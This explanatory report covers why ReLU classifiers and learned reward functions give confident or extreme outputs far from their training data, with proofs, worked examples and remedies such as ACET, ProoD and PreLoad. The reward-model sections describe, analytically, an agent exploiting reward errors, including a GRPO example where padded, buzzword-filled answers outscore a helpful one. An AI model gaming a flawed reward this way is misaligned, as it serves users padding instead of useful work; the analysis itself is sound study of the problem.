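# High confidence far from training data in ReLU networks and learned reward functions

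## What ReLU networks, confidence and learned rewards are

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) network is a neural network in which each unit outputs its input when that input is positive and zero otherwise. These networks recognize images, fit curves and score the behaviour of other AI systems. Each computes a function made of flat pieces that meet at their edges. Training shapes the pieces near the training data. Beyond that data, the outermost piece continues in a straight line however far the input moves.

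This can cause two problems. A classifier, which sorts inputs into categories, can assign almost full confidence to its prediction for an input unlike anything in its training set. A learned reward function, which developers fit to human judgments and then use to train an agent, can give very large or very negative scores to situations that no human judged. The reward problem is in one respect worse, because training makes the agent search for high scores, which can lead it to situations where the scores are wrong. How often either problem occurs is partly an empirical question, since the outermost linear piece may also be flat.

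### ReLU units and linear regions

A single unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, z, and outputs max(0, z). Consider a network with one input x and two such units, whose output is

f(x) = 2·max(0, x) − 3·max(0, x − 1).

| Range of x | First unit | Second unit | f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0 | off | off | 0 |
| 0 to 1 | on | off | 2x |
| above 1 | on | on | −x + 3 |

The curve is flat, climbs to 2 at x = 1, and then descends with slope −1. If all the training examples had x between 0 and 2, they would determine the climb and the start of the descent. At x = 1,000 the output is −997, and the training examples would provide no evidence about whether that value is sensible.

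Adding a layer keeps the function piecewise linear. If a third unit takes f as its input, the result is max(0, f(x)), which has one new break at x = 3, where f crosses zero, and stays at 0 from there on. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) explains the general case. One ReLU unit is a continuous piecewise-linear function with two regions, and a whole network only combines and composes such functions, so it is piecewise linear too. (Strictly, the pieces are affine, meaning linear plus a constant.) Conversely, for any continuous piecewise-linear function there is a ReLU network that represents it, so whether the outermost piece is steep or flat depends on training and initialization, not on the architecture alone.

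With many inputs and layers the bookkeeping needs matrices. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, write it out in full. Once the on/off state of every unit at x is known, a diagonal matrix Σ of ones and zeros can stand in for each ReLU layer. For one hidden layer with weights W₁, W₂ and constants b₁, b₂,

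f(x) = W₂Σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = Vx + a, with V = W₂ΣW₁ and a = W₂Σb₁ + b₂.

In the example at x = 2, both units are on, so V = 2 − 3 = −1 and a = (−3)(−1) = 3, which matches the last row of the table. Deeper networks multiply more matrices of the same kind. V and a stay fixed while the same units stay on, and the set of inputs that share one on/off pattern is called a linear region. Each unit adds one linear inequality, so a region is an intersection of half-spaces, which makes it convex with flat faces. N units allow at most 2^N patterns, so the number of regions is finite. Neighbouring regions can share the same affine function, as *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) points out, for instance when an entire layer is off in both.

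Finitely many bounded regions cannot cover an unbounded space, so some regions must extend to infinity. Hein and colleagues prove that, for any input x, the path from the origin through the points βx, with β growing, eventually enters a region it never leaves. A convex region contains the whole segment between any two of its points, so the path cannot return to a region it has left, and there are only finitely many regions to pass through. Once the path is in its last region, the output is β·Vx + a, a straight line in β whose slope is called the terminal slope. In the two-unit example, the terminal slope is −1 going right and 0 going left.

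The result covers convolutional and residual networks, average and max pooling, and "leaky" variants of ReLU. It does not cover the transformers behind today's language models, because their attention layers multiply quantities that both depend on the input. For a reward model built on a transformer, the geometry of linear regions is an analogy, or at best describes some of the model's parts.

### Logits, softmax and confidence

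A classifier with K classes outputs K raw scores, called logits, f₁ to f_K. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(f_k) / (exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_K)).

The classifier's confidence is its largest softmax probability. With logits 2, 1 and 0, the confidence is 0.67. With two classes, softmax reduces to the logistic function σ(d) = 1/(1 + exp(−d)), where d is the difference between the logits. This function is 0.5 at d = 0, 0.88 at d = 2 and 0.99995 at d = 10.

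People usually interpret p_k as an estimate of the probability that the input belongs to class k. They can test this interpretation against labelled examples near the training data, but there may be no labels far away. The formula depends on the gaps between logits and doesn't measure distance from the data. Multiplying the three logits above by ten raises the confidence from 0.67 to 0.99995 without changing the order of the classes. Moving outward inside an unbounded linear region has much the same effect, because the logits there change linearly. Hein and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, the confidence tends to 1 in almost every direction.

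### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

A probability near one half can have two different causes, and *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) illustrates both with a coin. Someone who knows that a coin is fair still cannot predict the next flip. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the outcome, and more flips do not reduce it. Someone who has flipped a new coin only a handful of times also has epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of data, because they don't yet know whether the coin is biased. A thousand flips would mostly settle that.

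More data does not always reduce epistemic uncertainty, which matters a good deal for extrapolation. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case in which every training example has X = 0 and a coin-flip label, while the label at X = 1 equals a hidden bit. A million examples at X = 0 leave the uncertainty about X = 1 at one full bit, while a single observation at X = 1 removes all of it. The construction is deliberately extreme, since real datasets usually have a few examples in the tails. Young also covers a version with noisy labels in which a small fraction η of the training examples come from X = 1. The uncertainty then does fall, but the number of examples needed grows like 1/η, so collecting more of the same data is a very slow way to learn about a range where examples are rare.

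A model is distance-aware if its epistemic uncertainty always rises with distance from its training examples. Not all models are, and in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) criticize the habit of assuming it. They also find the division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty too coarse for all the purposes researchers use it for, and show that the literature uses each term for several different mathematical quantities. The division is still good enough to separate uncertainty caused by noisy labels from uncertainty caused by missing ones.

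### How a reward function comes from comparisons

In reinforcement learning, an agent takes actions and receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) to raise the total reward. A video game supplies the reward itself, but nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer or a graceful backflip, so developers fit a reward function to human data. The data may be demonstrations, in which case the task is to find a reward that the demonstrated behaviour would maximize. For language models, the data are more often comparisons, because people find it easier to pick the better of two responses than to write a good one (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*).

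The modern method goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). Human raters watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and chose the better clip in each pair. A neural network learned to predict their choices while the agent trained to maximize the sum of the network's predicted rewards.

The link between choices and rewards is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each item a positive strength p and sets the probability of preferring A to B at p_A/(p_A + p_B). Writing p = exp(r) turns this into

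P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)).

Christiano and colleagues compare the scheme to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. Training minimizes −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over the comparisons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as ordinary logistic regression on reward differences. The reward model is therefore a two-class classifier whose logits are the two rewards.

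The predicted preference depends only on the difference between two rewards. Rewards of 3 and 1 imply the same preference as 103 and 101, and for a language model the added constant can vary from prompt to prompt. The zero point of a learned reward is arbitrary, so Christiano and colleagues rescaled theirs to a mean of zero and a fixed spread before the agent used them.

The loss also keeps falling as the gap widens. When raters agree on every pair of a certain kind, the comparisons set no upper limit on the gap, so only regularization or early stopping can limit it. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that the usual practice is to train for a single pass through the data to avoid overfitting. Christiano and colleagues noticed that human raters make mistakes at some constant rate, even when one option is clearly better, so they assumed a 10%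 chance that the rater answers at random. This keeps the implied preference probability at or below 95% but doesn't limit the reward itself.

Once language-model developers have a reward model, they commonly freeze it and train the language model to score highly on it. Sun and van der Schaar describe the version that uses the PPO algorithm, with a penalty that grows as the language model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model. The penalty discourages large departures but doesn't rule them out.

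### A large reward and a confident one

A classifier outputs a probability, though that probability may be unreliable. A plain reward network outputs a single number, such as 20.0, with no estimate of uncertainty. People who call such a network "confident" can mean two things. They can mean the probability that one response is preferred to another, which is implied by the difference between their rewards. Or they can mean only that the score comes with no warning that it may be wrong, so the agent is trained on it as if it were accurate.

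*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the missing warning. A prompt asks for a brief, practical tip. One response complies and scores 8.0, while another is padded with bold type and repeated buzzwords and scores 20.0. The training algorithm, GRPO, subtracts the average score of a group of four responses, here 9.0, from each score and divides the result by the group's spread. The good response gets a weight of −0.15 and the padded one gets +1.66. Because GRPO receives only the scores, training pushes the language model toward padding. This single case was chosen to illustrate the problem and doesn't show how common it is.

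Suppose r(A) = 3 and r(B) = 1, which implies a 0.88 probability that A is preferred. If each reward is known to within 0.5, the true gap lies between 1 and 3, and the probability between 0.73 and 0.95. If each is known only to within 4, the gap lies between −6 and 10, and the probability between almost 0 and almost 1. A plain reward network outputs 3 and 1 in both cases, so its output doesn't show how uncertain the rewards are. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework from ETH Zurich for comparing reward models that estimate their uncertainty, computes its bounds this way and counts a prediction as confident only when the two reward intervals do not overlap.

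The same work distinguishes aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty in the Bradley–Terry model. The rater's choice is noisy but the underlying reward is a fixed function, so all the aleatoric uncertainty is in the choice and any uncertainty about the reward is epistemic. A preference of 0.88 therefore describes how often raters would disagree and does not indicate how many comparisons it is based on.

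The result about classifiers carries over to preferences in one respect. If the reward is a ReLU network, and one response stays fixed while the other moves outward along a ray where the reward's slope is eventually constant and nonzero, the reward difference grows without limit and the implied preference probability tends to 0 or 1. This is an inference from the algebra, since Hein and colleagues tested image classifiers rather than rewards.

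### Extreme values and unseen features

This report covers inputs that are out-of-distribution, or unlike the training data, because a familiar feature takes an extreme value. A reward model trained on responses of 50 to 500 words may have to score one of 5,000, or a driving reward may be applied to a speed far above any in its training data. Length and speed varied during training, so the network has learned some slope for each and extrapolates beyond the data.

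A feature that never appeared in training raises a different problem. If an input was zero in every training example, the data do not affect the weights that connect it to the first layer. Those weights keep their random starting values, or shrink toward zero if the training procedure penalizes large weights. The network's response to the feature therefore reflects the initialization rather than a learned trend. Real inputs often combine both problems. An image of random noise with its pixel values multiplied by a constant has familiar pixels at extreme brightness, in a pattern that no photograph shows.

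## Image classifiers that become certain when noise is scaled up

Multiplying every pixel of an image by the same number moves the image along a straight ray from the origin, the point where all pixels are zero. In 2018 Hein and colleagues proved that a ReLU classifier's confidence tends to 1 along almost every such ray. They then measured how much they had to scale images of random noise before trained classifiers became 99.9% confident. For a classifier of handwritten digits, the median factor was only 1.5.

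### Why confidence tends to 1 along a ray

A ray can't return to a convex region it has left, and there are only finitely many regions. Beyond some value of β, the ray therefore stays in one region, where the network computes Vx + a.

From there on, the logit of class k is

f_k(βx) = β·s_k + a_k,

where s_k, the terminal slope of class k, is the k-th row of V multiplied by x. Let m be the class with the largest slope. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by exp(f_m) gives

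p_m = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(β(s_k − s_m) + a_k − a_m)),

where the sum runs over all the other classes. Every difference s_k − s_m is negative, so each exponential shrinks to 0 as β grows, and p_m tends to 1. The constants a_k can delay this but can't prevent it.

A small example with three classes shows the delay. Suppose the logits in the last region are 0.3β for class A, 0.2β + 1 for class B and −0.1β for class C.

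| β | Logits of A, B, C | Predicted class | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3, 1.2, −0.1 | B | 0.60 |
| 10 | 3, 3, −1 | A and B tie | 0.50 |
| 50 | 15, 11, −5 | A | 0.98 |
| 100 | 30, 21, −10 | A | 0.9999 |

Confidence falls at first, while A's logit catches up with B's, which starts higher. It then rises and passes 99.9% at β ≈ 79. This distance depends mainly on the gap between the two largest slopes, which is 0.1 here. If the gap were 0.01, confidence would not pass 99.9% until β ≈ 790. The theorem guarantees that the network eventually becomes nearly certain, but if the slopes are almost equal, this may happen only at a very large distance.

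### Ties, flat regions and single features

The proof requires one class to have a strictly larger slope than all the others. If two rows of V are identical, two classes have the same slope in every direction, so Hein and colleagues assume that no region has a V with two identical rows. Even when the rows differ, two classes can tie for inputs x where the difference between the two rows, multiplied by x, equals zero. These inputs form a flat surface through the origin (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three), which has no volume. There are finitely many regions and pairs of classes, so all these surfaces together still have no volume. These surfaces are the exceptions that "almost any" input allows for, and a random noise image has zero probability of landing on one.

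Hein and colleagues consider the condition on the rows very weak. They can hardly imagine a normally trained network violating it unless the network's output is constant. The output can be constant, though, because every unit in one layer may be off in the last region. V is then a matrix of zeros, so all its rows are identical.

Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, tested several classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. They moved photographs from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with different classes, further and further in random directions and averaged each classifier's confidence over 100 such paths. Nearly all the classifiers reached maximal confidence, including some whose training had lowered their confidence on unrelated images. The only exceptions were their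 own modified design and GOOD, a classifier trained to keep its confidence low in a whole neighbourhood of each unrelated image. In every outer region they examined, all the inputs to GOOD's last layer of ReLU units were negative, so those units output zero and the logits stopped changing. They add that this is not guaranteed in directions they did not try.

These paths started from a photograph instead of the origin, but the theorem still applies because the argument about regions works for any straight path.

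*Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) shows that confidence also tends to 1 when only one feature grows. The paper was motivated by medical data, where a patient may have one extreme measurement and otherwise ordinary values. The result requires that V in the last region has no zero entries and that the growing feature affects each class's logit by a different amount. This condition fails when a boundary between classes runs parallel to the feature's axis, because moving along that axis then leaves the prediction unchanged. In a toy dataset of two interleaved half-moons, about 6.3% of the plotted points had a V with a zero entry, all of them in one outer region.

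The proof does not cover smooth activation functions such as GELU, which many language models use in place of ReLU. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) measured a GELU network that diverged on both sides, even though a single GELU unit grows linearly on one side and fades to zero on the other. They treat the ReLU theorem as established but warn that it does not automatically extend to smooth activations.

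### Why adjusting the output does not help

Temperature scaling divides every logit by a constant T before the softmax. Developers choose T on held-out examples so that, for example, predictions with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Far from the data, dividing by T shrinks the gaps between the slopes but keeps their order, so confidence still approaches 1 as β grows. In the three-class example, T = 10 raises the β at which confidence reaches 99.9% from about 79 to about 701. A larger T raises it further but also lowers confidence on ordinary images, so a sufficiently distant input still gets higher confidence than ordinary images do.

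A reject option lets the classifier decline to answer when its confidence is below a threshold. This can catch an ambiguous photograph near the boundary between two classes, but scaled noise gets through because the classifier's confidence on such noise is above any threshold that ordinary images could pass.

Ulmer and Cinà found a related weakness in other measures computed from the same outputs: the entropy of the predicted probabilities, their variance across several networks, and mutual information, which is meant to isolate epistemic uncertainty. Under the same kind of condition on V, each measure settles at a fixed value as one feature grows, so it no longer distinguishes a distant input from a much more distant one. This happens even when the measure averages over an ensemble of networks or over random dropout masks. The fixed value need not be low, since an ensemble's average remains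 uncertain if its members favour different classes far from the training data. Ulmer and Cinà saw fewer large regions of constant certainty in an ensemble trained to keep its members diverse.

### How far noise has to be scaled

The theorem concerns a limit, so it does not give the factor by which an image must be scaled up before a classifier becomes nearly certain. Hein and colleagues measured this factor on classifiers for four datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographed house numbers), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The MNIST classifier was a small LeNet-type convolutional network, and the others were residual networks. All were trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is known to reduce overconfidence. For each of 10,000 images of uniform random noise, with pixel values between 0 and 1, they searched for the smallest factor of at least 1 that gave 99.9% confidence.

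| Trained on | Median factor for 99.9% confidence | Share above 95% confidence after projection |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 99.8% |

The scaling factors are small enough to matter wherever inputs have no fixed upper limit. Valid pixels, however, lie between 0 and 1, so most of the scaled inputs were not valid images, and the theorem, which requires an unbounded input space, does not directly apply to real images.

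The last column of the table shows how often the confidence still exceeded 95% after the scaled noise was projected back into the valid range, which sets every pixel above 1 to exactly 1. It did so almost every time. At a factor of 9.9, about nine in ten pixels exceed 1, so the projected image is mostly white with scattered darker specks. It is a valid image but looks nothing like a photograph. The theorem does not imply this result, because the projected image is no longer far out on the ray. The result shows that following the ray is a way to find valid images on which the classifier is badly overconfident.

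### Radial basis function networks

Not every classifier behaves like this. A radial basis function (RBF) network responds to an input according to its distance from stored examples. With one term for each training example x_l, its logits are

f_k(x) = Σ α_kl · exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²),

where γ sets how quickly the response fades. Far from all the examples, every term is close to zero, so all the logits are close to zero and the softmax gives each of the K classes a probability near 1/K. Hein and colleagues describe this as well known in outline, and they supply an explicit distance.

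Let r be the distance from x to the nearest training example. No exponential can exceed exp(−γr²), so two logits can differ by at most A·exp(−γr²), where A is the largest sum, over all training examples, of the absolute differences between two classes' weights. If this bound is no larger than log(1 + Kε), every class probability lies within ε of 1/K. Solving for r gives the condition

r² ≥ (1/γ) · log(A / log(1 + Kε)).

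With ten classes, γ = 1, A = 100 and ε = 0.01, every probability lies between 0.09 and 0.11 once r exceeds about 2.64. Making the weights a hundred times larger raises this distance only to about 3.40, because A appears inside a logarithm. A ReLU network generally has no such distance. The authors described finding a class of neural networks with a comparable guarantee as a very important open problem.

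### Training on noise: CEDA and ACET

In the meantime they tried to lower confidence through training. Their simpler method, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), adds noise images to the training data and penalizes the classifier for being confident about them. It minimizes

average of −log p_y(x) over training images + λ · average of log(max_k p_k(z)) over noise images z.

The first term is the usual classification loss, with y the correct label. The second is smallest when all K probabilities equal 1/K. Training used λ = 1, so half of each batch was noise. Half the noise images were training images with their pixels shuffled, and the other half had pixels drawn at random. Each noise image was then blurred, and its contrast was stretched to fill the valid range.

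Low confidence on sampled noise does not guarantee low confidence on slightly different noise. Adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET) therefore searches around each noise image z for the worst case, and replaces the second term with

λ · average over z of the largest value of log(max_k p_k(u)) for any u within 0.3 of z in every pixel.

Finding the exact worst case is impractical, so each training step takes 40 small steps toward higher confidence and penalizes the confidence reached. The tests used a considerably stronger search of 200 steps, which produced images called adversarial noise. Neither these nor the original noise images resembled anything in the training data. The table gives the average confidence on both kinds. The ideal value is 0.10 for the first three datasets and 0.01 for CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

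| Trained on | Test images | Normal training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | noise | 0.463 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| MNIST | adversarial noise | 1.000 | 0.102 | 0.162 |
| SVHN | noise | 0.720 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| SVHN | adversarial noise | 1.000 | 0.946 | 0.101 |
| CIFAR-10 | noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| CIFAR-10 | adversarial noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| CIFAR-100 | noise | 0.614 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
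| CIFAR-100 | adversarial noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.013 |

CEDA solved the problem for noise like that in its training set, but on three of the four datasets, a short search near such noise still found images that the network classified with almost full confidence. With ACET, confidence stayed low in both tests. Neither method reduced accuracy much. On CIFAR-10, for example, the error rate was 8.87% with normal training, 8.87% with CEDA and 8.44% with ACET.

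Both methods also lowered confidence on some real images that neither had used in training. The CIFAR-10 classifier's average confidence on house numbers fell from 0.800 to 0.327 with CEDA and 0.263 with ACET. On CIFAR-100 photographs, which look much more like its training data, its average confidence barely changed (0.764 originally, 0.761 with CEDA and 0.764 with ACET). The digit classifier's confidence on handwritten letters fell only from 0.821 to 0.752 with ACET, though part of that confidence is reasonable, since a handwritten "o" can be identical to a zero.

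With the ACET classifiers, the median scaling factor rose from 1.5 to about 3 × 10¹⁵ on MNIST, from 28.1 to 49.8 on SVHN and from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10, but stayed at 9.9 on CIFAR-100. The huge factor on MNIST means that the differences between the logits barely changed as the input was scaled, so for practical purposes ACET had removed the problem on that dataset. The theorem still applied, however, and scaling could still raise confidence to 99.9%.

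After projection into the valid range, however, no scaled noise image received more than 95% confidence from the MNIST or CIFAR-100 classifiers, while 3.4% did on CIFAR-10 and 50.2% on SVHN. So on CIFAR-100, ACET removed the overconfidence on valid images but didn't change the distance at which it appeared outside the valid range. This makes sense because ACET's training noise fills only the valid range, and its loss doesn't directly constrain the slopes beyond it.

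Later tests were less favourable to ACET even near its training noise. Training for uniform confidence makes the output flat around noise images, so a search that follows the slope can stall before it finds a confident image nearby. Meinke and colleagues used a wider range of attacks to get around this. They also retrained ACET with photographs as the unrelated images and allowed each pixel to change by only 0.01. They measured the chance that a genuine test image receives higher confidence than an unrelated one. For a CIFAR-10 classifier with house numbers as the unrelated images, this chance was 99.3% before the attacks and at most 4.6% after them. For smooth noise, it fell from 99.9% to at most 40.2%. The setup differs too much from the 2018 one for these results to overturn the original figures, but they suggest that the original search was too weak to establish the worst case.

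### Changing the architecture

Hein and colleagues concluded that only a different architecture could remove the limit. An early answer came from Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*. They kept the ReLU classifier but mixed its output with a uniform guess:

p(k|x) = w(x)·p_network(k|x) + (1 − w(x))/K.

The weight w(x) compares two estimates of how common inputs like x are, one fitted to the training images and the other to a large collection of unrelated images. Each estimate is a sum of 100 Gaussian bumps. If every bump for the unrelated images is wider than every bump for the training images, the training estimate fades faster with distance, so w(x) tends to 0 and every probability tends to 1/K. As with the RBF network, one can derive an explicit distance beyond which every probability is within any chosen tolerance of 1/K. The mixing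 never changes which class is the most probable, so it does not by itself reduce accuracy. The method is weaker near the training data, where Meinke and colleagues later judged Gaussian bumps too crude to separate complex photographs.

The paper's own design, ProoD, uses the same formula but computes w(x) with a second ReLU network, whose final weights must all be negative. That network's last hidden units can't output negative numbers, so if at least one of them keeps growing along a ray, the negative weights drive the network's score to minus infinity and w(x) to 0. A search for directions in which w(x) stays high produced 100 directions, and w(x) fell to 0 in all of them. On CIFAR-10, the combined classifier was 94.99% accurate, compared with 95.01% for a normal one.

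A simpler idea is to add one more class, "none of the above", and train it on unrelated images. With an ordinary logit this offers no guarantee, because the new class has a terminal slope like any other and another class may have a larger one. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, changed the logit so that the extra class wins far away. Their method, PreLoad, starts from the network's last hidden features G(x). The original classes keep their usual logits,

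z_k = w_k · G(x) + b_k,

while the extra class has

z_extra = w_extra · G(x)² + b_extra,

with each feature squared separately and every entry of w_extra positive. In the last linear region the features grow at most in proportion to β, so the original logits do too. The extra logit grows with β² and eventually overtakes them all. The authors prove that for almost any direction the probability of the extra class tends to 1, provided that the features keep growing.

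If the features instead become constant, as they did in GOOD, the extra logit becomes constant too. The paper has a weaker theorem that still applies. It rules out a limiting confidence of exactly 1 in any original class, but would allow 0.9999.

The guarantee also doesn't specify how far from the training data an input must be before the extra class becomes the most likely. Suppose a single feature equals β, the largest original logit is 5β and the extra logit is 0.02β². At β = 100 the logits are 500 and 200, so the extra class has essentially no probability. It becomes the most likely class only beyond β = 250. In a real network, this distance depends on training, which combines the usual loss on the original classes with a loss that trains the network to assign 300,000 unrelated images to the extra class.

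To test inputs far from the training data, Rashid and colleagues multiplied uniform noise by 10,000. They set a threshold that accepts 95% of real test images and measured the share of scaled noise images that also passed. The table shows averages over five training runs. It includes Outlier Exposure, which trains a classifier to give uniform probabilities on unrelated images, much as CEDA does on noise.

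| Trained on | Normal training | Ordinary "none" class | Outlier Exposure | PreLoad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100.0% | 0.0% | 56.6% | 0.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 100.0% | 53.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| SVHN | 99.4% | 80.0% | 99.4% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100.0% | 20.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100.0% | 20.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

The ordinary "none" class averaged 20%, with a reported error of 20 points, which is exactly what you would get if one run in five failed completely and the other four succeeded. This fits the theory, since in each run the extra class either ends up with the largest slope or doesn't. PreLoad also accepted none of the far-away inputs made by moving noise images in random directions instead of scaling them.

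The tests covered noise at normal brightness and at 10,000 times that, and PreLoad rejected both. They did not cover the factors in between, such as 1.5 to 28, at which the 2018 classifiers became certain. PreLoad's behaviour at these factors depends on the scale at which its extra logit becomes the largest, which its theorems do not specify.

On more realistic inputs, PreLoad did about as well as the ordinary "none" class. Averaged over six sets of other images and noise, the CIFAR-10 classifier wrongly accepted 6.0% of inputs with PreLoad, 5.7% with the ordinary class and 51.1% with normal training. Squaring the features therefore protects against high confidence far from the training data, but the gain on realistic inputs seems to come mostly from training on unrelated images. That training did not help the CIFAR-100 classifier reject CIFAR-10 photographs. It accepted 80.5% of them with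 PreLoad, slightly more than the 79.2% with normal training.

Some networks avoid the limit without an extra class. Rashid and colleagues point out that layer normalization, which rescales a layer's outputs to a fixed spread for each input, keeps the logits bounded, so confidence can't tend to 1. Batch normalization doesn't guarantee this, because it controls the logits only on the training data. Bounded logits can still be far enough apart to give very high confidence, and the size of the bound depends on training. For regression, *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that a single layer normalization keeps the average output of infinitely wide trained networks bounded, and that a low training loss alone would not ensure this.

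## Networks fitted to curves and tested beyond their training range

A classifier's confidence cannot exceed 1, so it reveals little about how far the logits have drifted. A regression network predicts a number that researchers can compare with the true value at any distance from the training data. Plain reward networks also output a number with no upper limit, so they resemble regression networks more than classifiers.

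The proof that a ReLU network eventually becomes linear along any ray doesn't show how far out this happens. Experiments since 2020 show that small networks usually become linear almost immediately beyond the training data, so they continue a curve correctly only if the curve is straight from there on.

### How soon the predictions become straight

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, trained ReLU networks on quadratics, sums of cosines, sums of square roots and sums of absolute values. The inputs had 1, 2 or 8 dimensions and came from a box or sphere that extended 0.5 or 1 from the origin. For each trained network, they picked 5,000 random directions and recorded about 100 predictions along each one, from the edge of the training region to ten times the region's size beyond that edge. They fitted a straight line to the predictions and calculated R², the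 share of the variation that the line accounts for. An R² of 1 means that the predictions all lie exactly on the line.

Across more than 2,000 combinations of dataset and training settings, over 96% of the R² values were above 0.99. The paper's main text describes them as "always" above 0.99, which is a slight overstatement. The networks' predictions were usually straighter than a true parabola or square root, which have R² values of about 0.96 and 0.98 when measured in the same way from x = 1 to x = 11. R² measures only straightness, so a prediction with a high R² can still have the wrong slope.

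A network that becomes straight so early can match only targets that are nearly linear along each direction from the origin. Consistent with this, the networks extrapolated badly on quadratics, cosines and square roots, and well on linear functions across many training settings. They extrapolated |x₁| + |x₂| well only with suitable settings. This function is linear along each ray from the origin, but its slope varies between rays.

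### The neural tangent kernel

To explain the early straightening, Xu and colleagues used the neural tangent kernel (NTK), a tool for analysing how very wide networks train. The kernel K(x, x′) compares two inputs, x and x′. Each input has a list of how much a slight increase in each weight would change the network's output, and the kernel is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists. A large value means that a training step on x also changes the prediction at x′ a lot.

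In an ordinary network the kernel changes during training, because the weights change. It stays fixed in an idealized limit where the layers are infinitely wide, the random starting weights have a particular scale and the training steps are infinitely small. Each weight then barely moves. With squared loss, and averaged over the random starting weights, the trained network's output is

f(x) = c₁K(x, x₁) + … + c_nK(x, x_n),

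where x₁ to x_n are the training inputs and the coefficients c depend on the training inputs and labels. Since K has an explicit formula for ReLU networks, mathematicians can work out what f does far from the data.

Xu and colleagues prove that, for a network with one hidden layer in this limit, the slope along any direction approaches a fixed value, the terminal slope. At distance t from the origin, the slope differs from the terminal slope by at most a constant divided by t.

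The reason is easiest to see with a single input. Each hidden unit computes max(0, wx + b), which has a kink at x = −b/w, and the network's slope can change only at these kinks. If w and b come from the same normal distribution, the share of kinks to the right of t is arctan(1/t)/π, which is 25% at t = 1, 3.2% at t = 10 and 0.32% at t = 100. Training barely moves the kinks in this limit, so few are far enough out to change the slope there. The proof for many inputs also relies on an angle that shrinks with distance, as arctan(1/t) does here.

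An infinitely wide network has infinitely many kinks and may never enter a last linear region. It only approaches its final slope, whereas a finite network reaches its final slope exactly. The constant in the bound depends on the training data and the direction, so the theorem does not give a specific distance. The theorem also covers only networks with one hidden layer. The evidence that deeper networks of ordinary width straighten early comes from the experiments, which included networks with two and four layers of weights.

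Ziomek and colleagues later proved a less precise theorem that covers more layers. They show that, for infinitely wide, fully connected ReLU networks of any depth without normalization, some training sets make the average output grow without limit. They do not show that every training set does this, or how quickly the slope settles.

### Training data far from the origin

Kim (2025), in *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel*, keeps the test point near the origin and moves all the training data infinitely far away in one direction, whereas Xu and colleagues keep the training data in place and move the test point away from the origin. With the same kind of network, one hidden layer in the infinite-width limit, Kim finds that the predictions near the origin become quadratic.

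The test point ends up far from the data in both arrangements, but they differ because the kernel depends on where the points lie relative to the origin as well as on how far apart they are. In one dimension, half of the kinks lie between −1 and 1, and infinitely many tiny kinks can add up to a smooth curve. Intuitively, a test point moving away from the origin passes most of the kinks, while Kim's test points lie among them.

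Kim's result therefore does not contradict the linear one. It is also purely theoretical, and a finite ReLU network is piecewise linear everywhere, including near the origin. Developers commonly shift their inputs to average zero, which usually puts the origin among the training data, and Kim's case then does not apply.

### What determines the slope

For networks with a single input, the terminal slope has a simple description that does not need the NTK. Hanin (2021), in *Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D*, studies the networks with one hidden ReLU layer that fit the training points exactly with the smallest sum of squared weights. This corresponds to training with an extremely weak penalty on large weights. Beyond the data, each of these networks continues the straight line through the last two training points on that side.

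Suppose the target is x², with a training point every 0.1 from −3 to 3. The last two points on the right are (2.9, 8.41) and (3, 9), so the network's slope beyond x = 3 is 5.9. At x = 6 the network predicts 26.7, while the true value is 36. The other 59 training points have no effect on this prediction. If noise raises the last label by 0.1, to 9.1, the slope becomes 6.9 and the prediction at x = 6 rises by 3.1, to 29.8.

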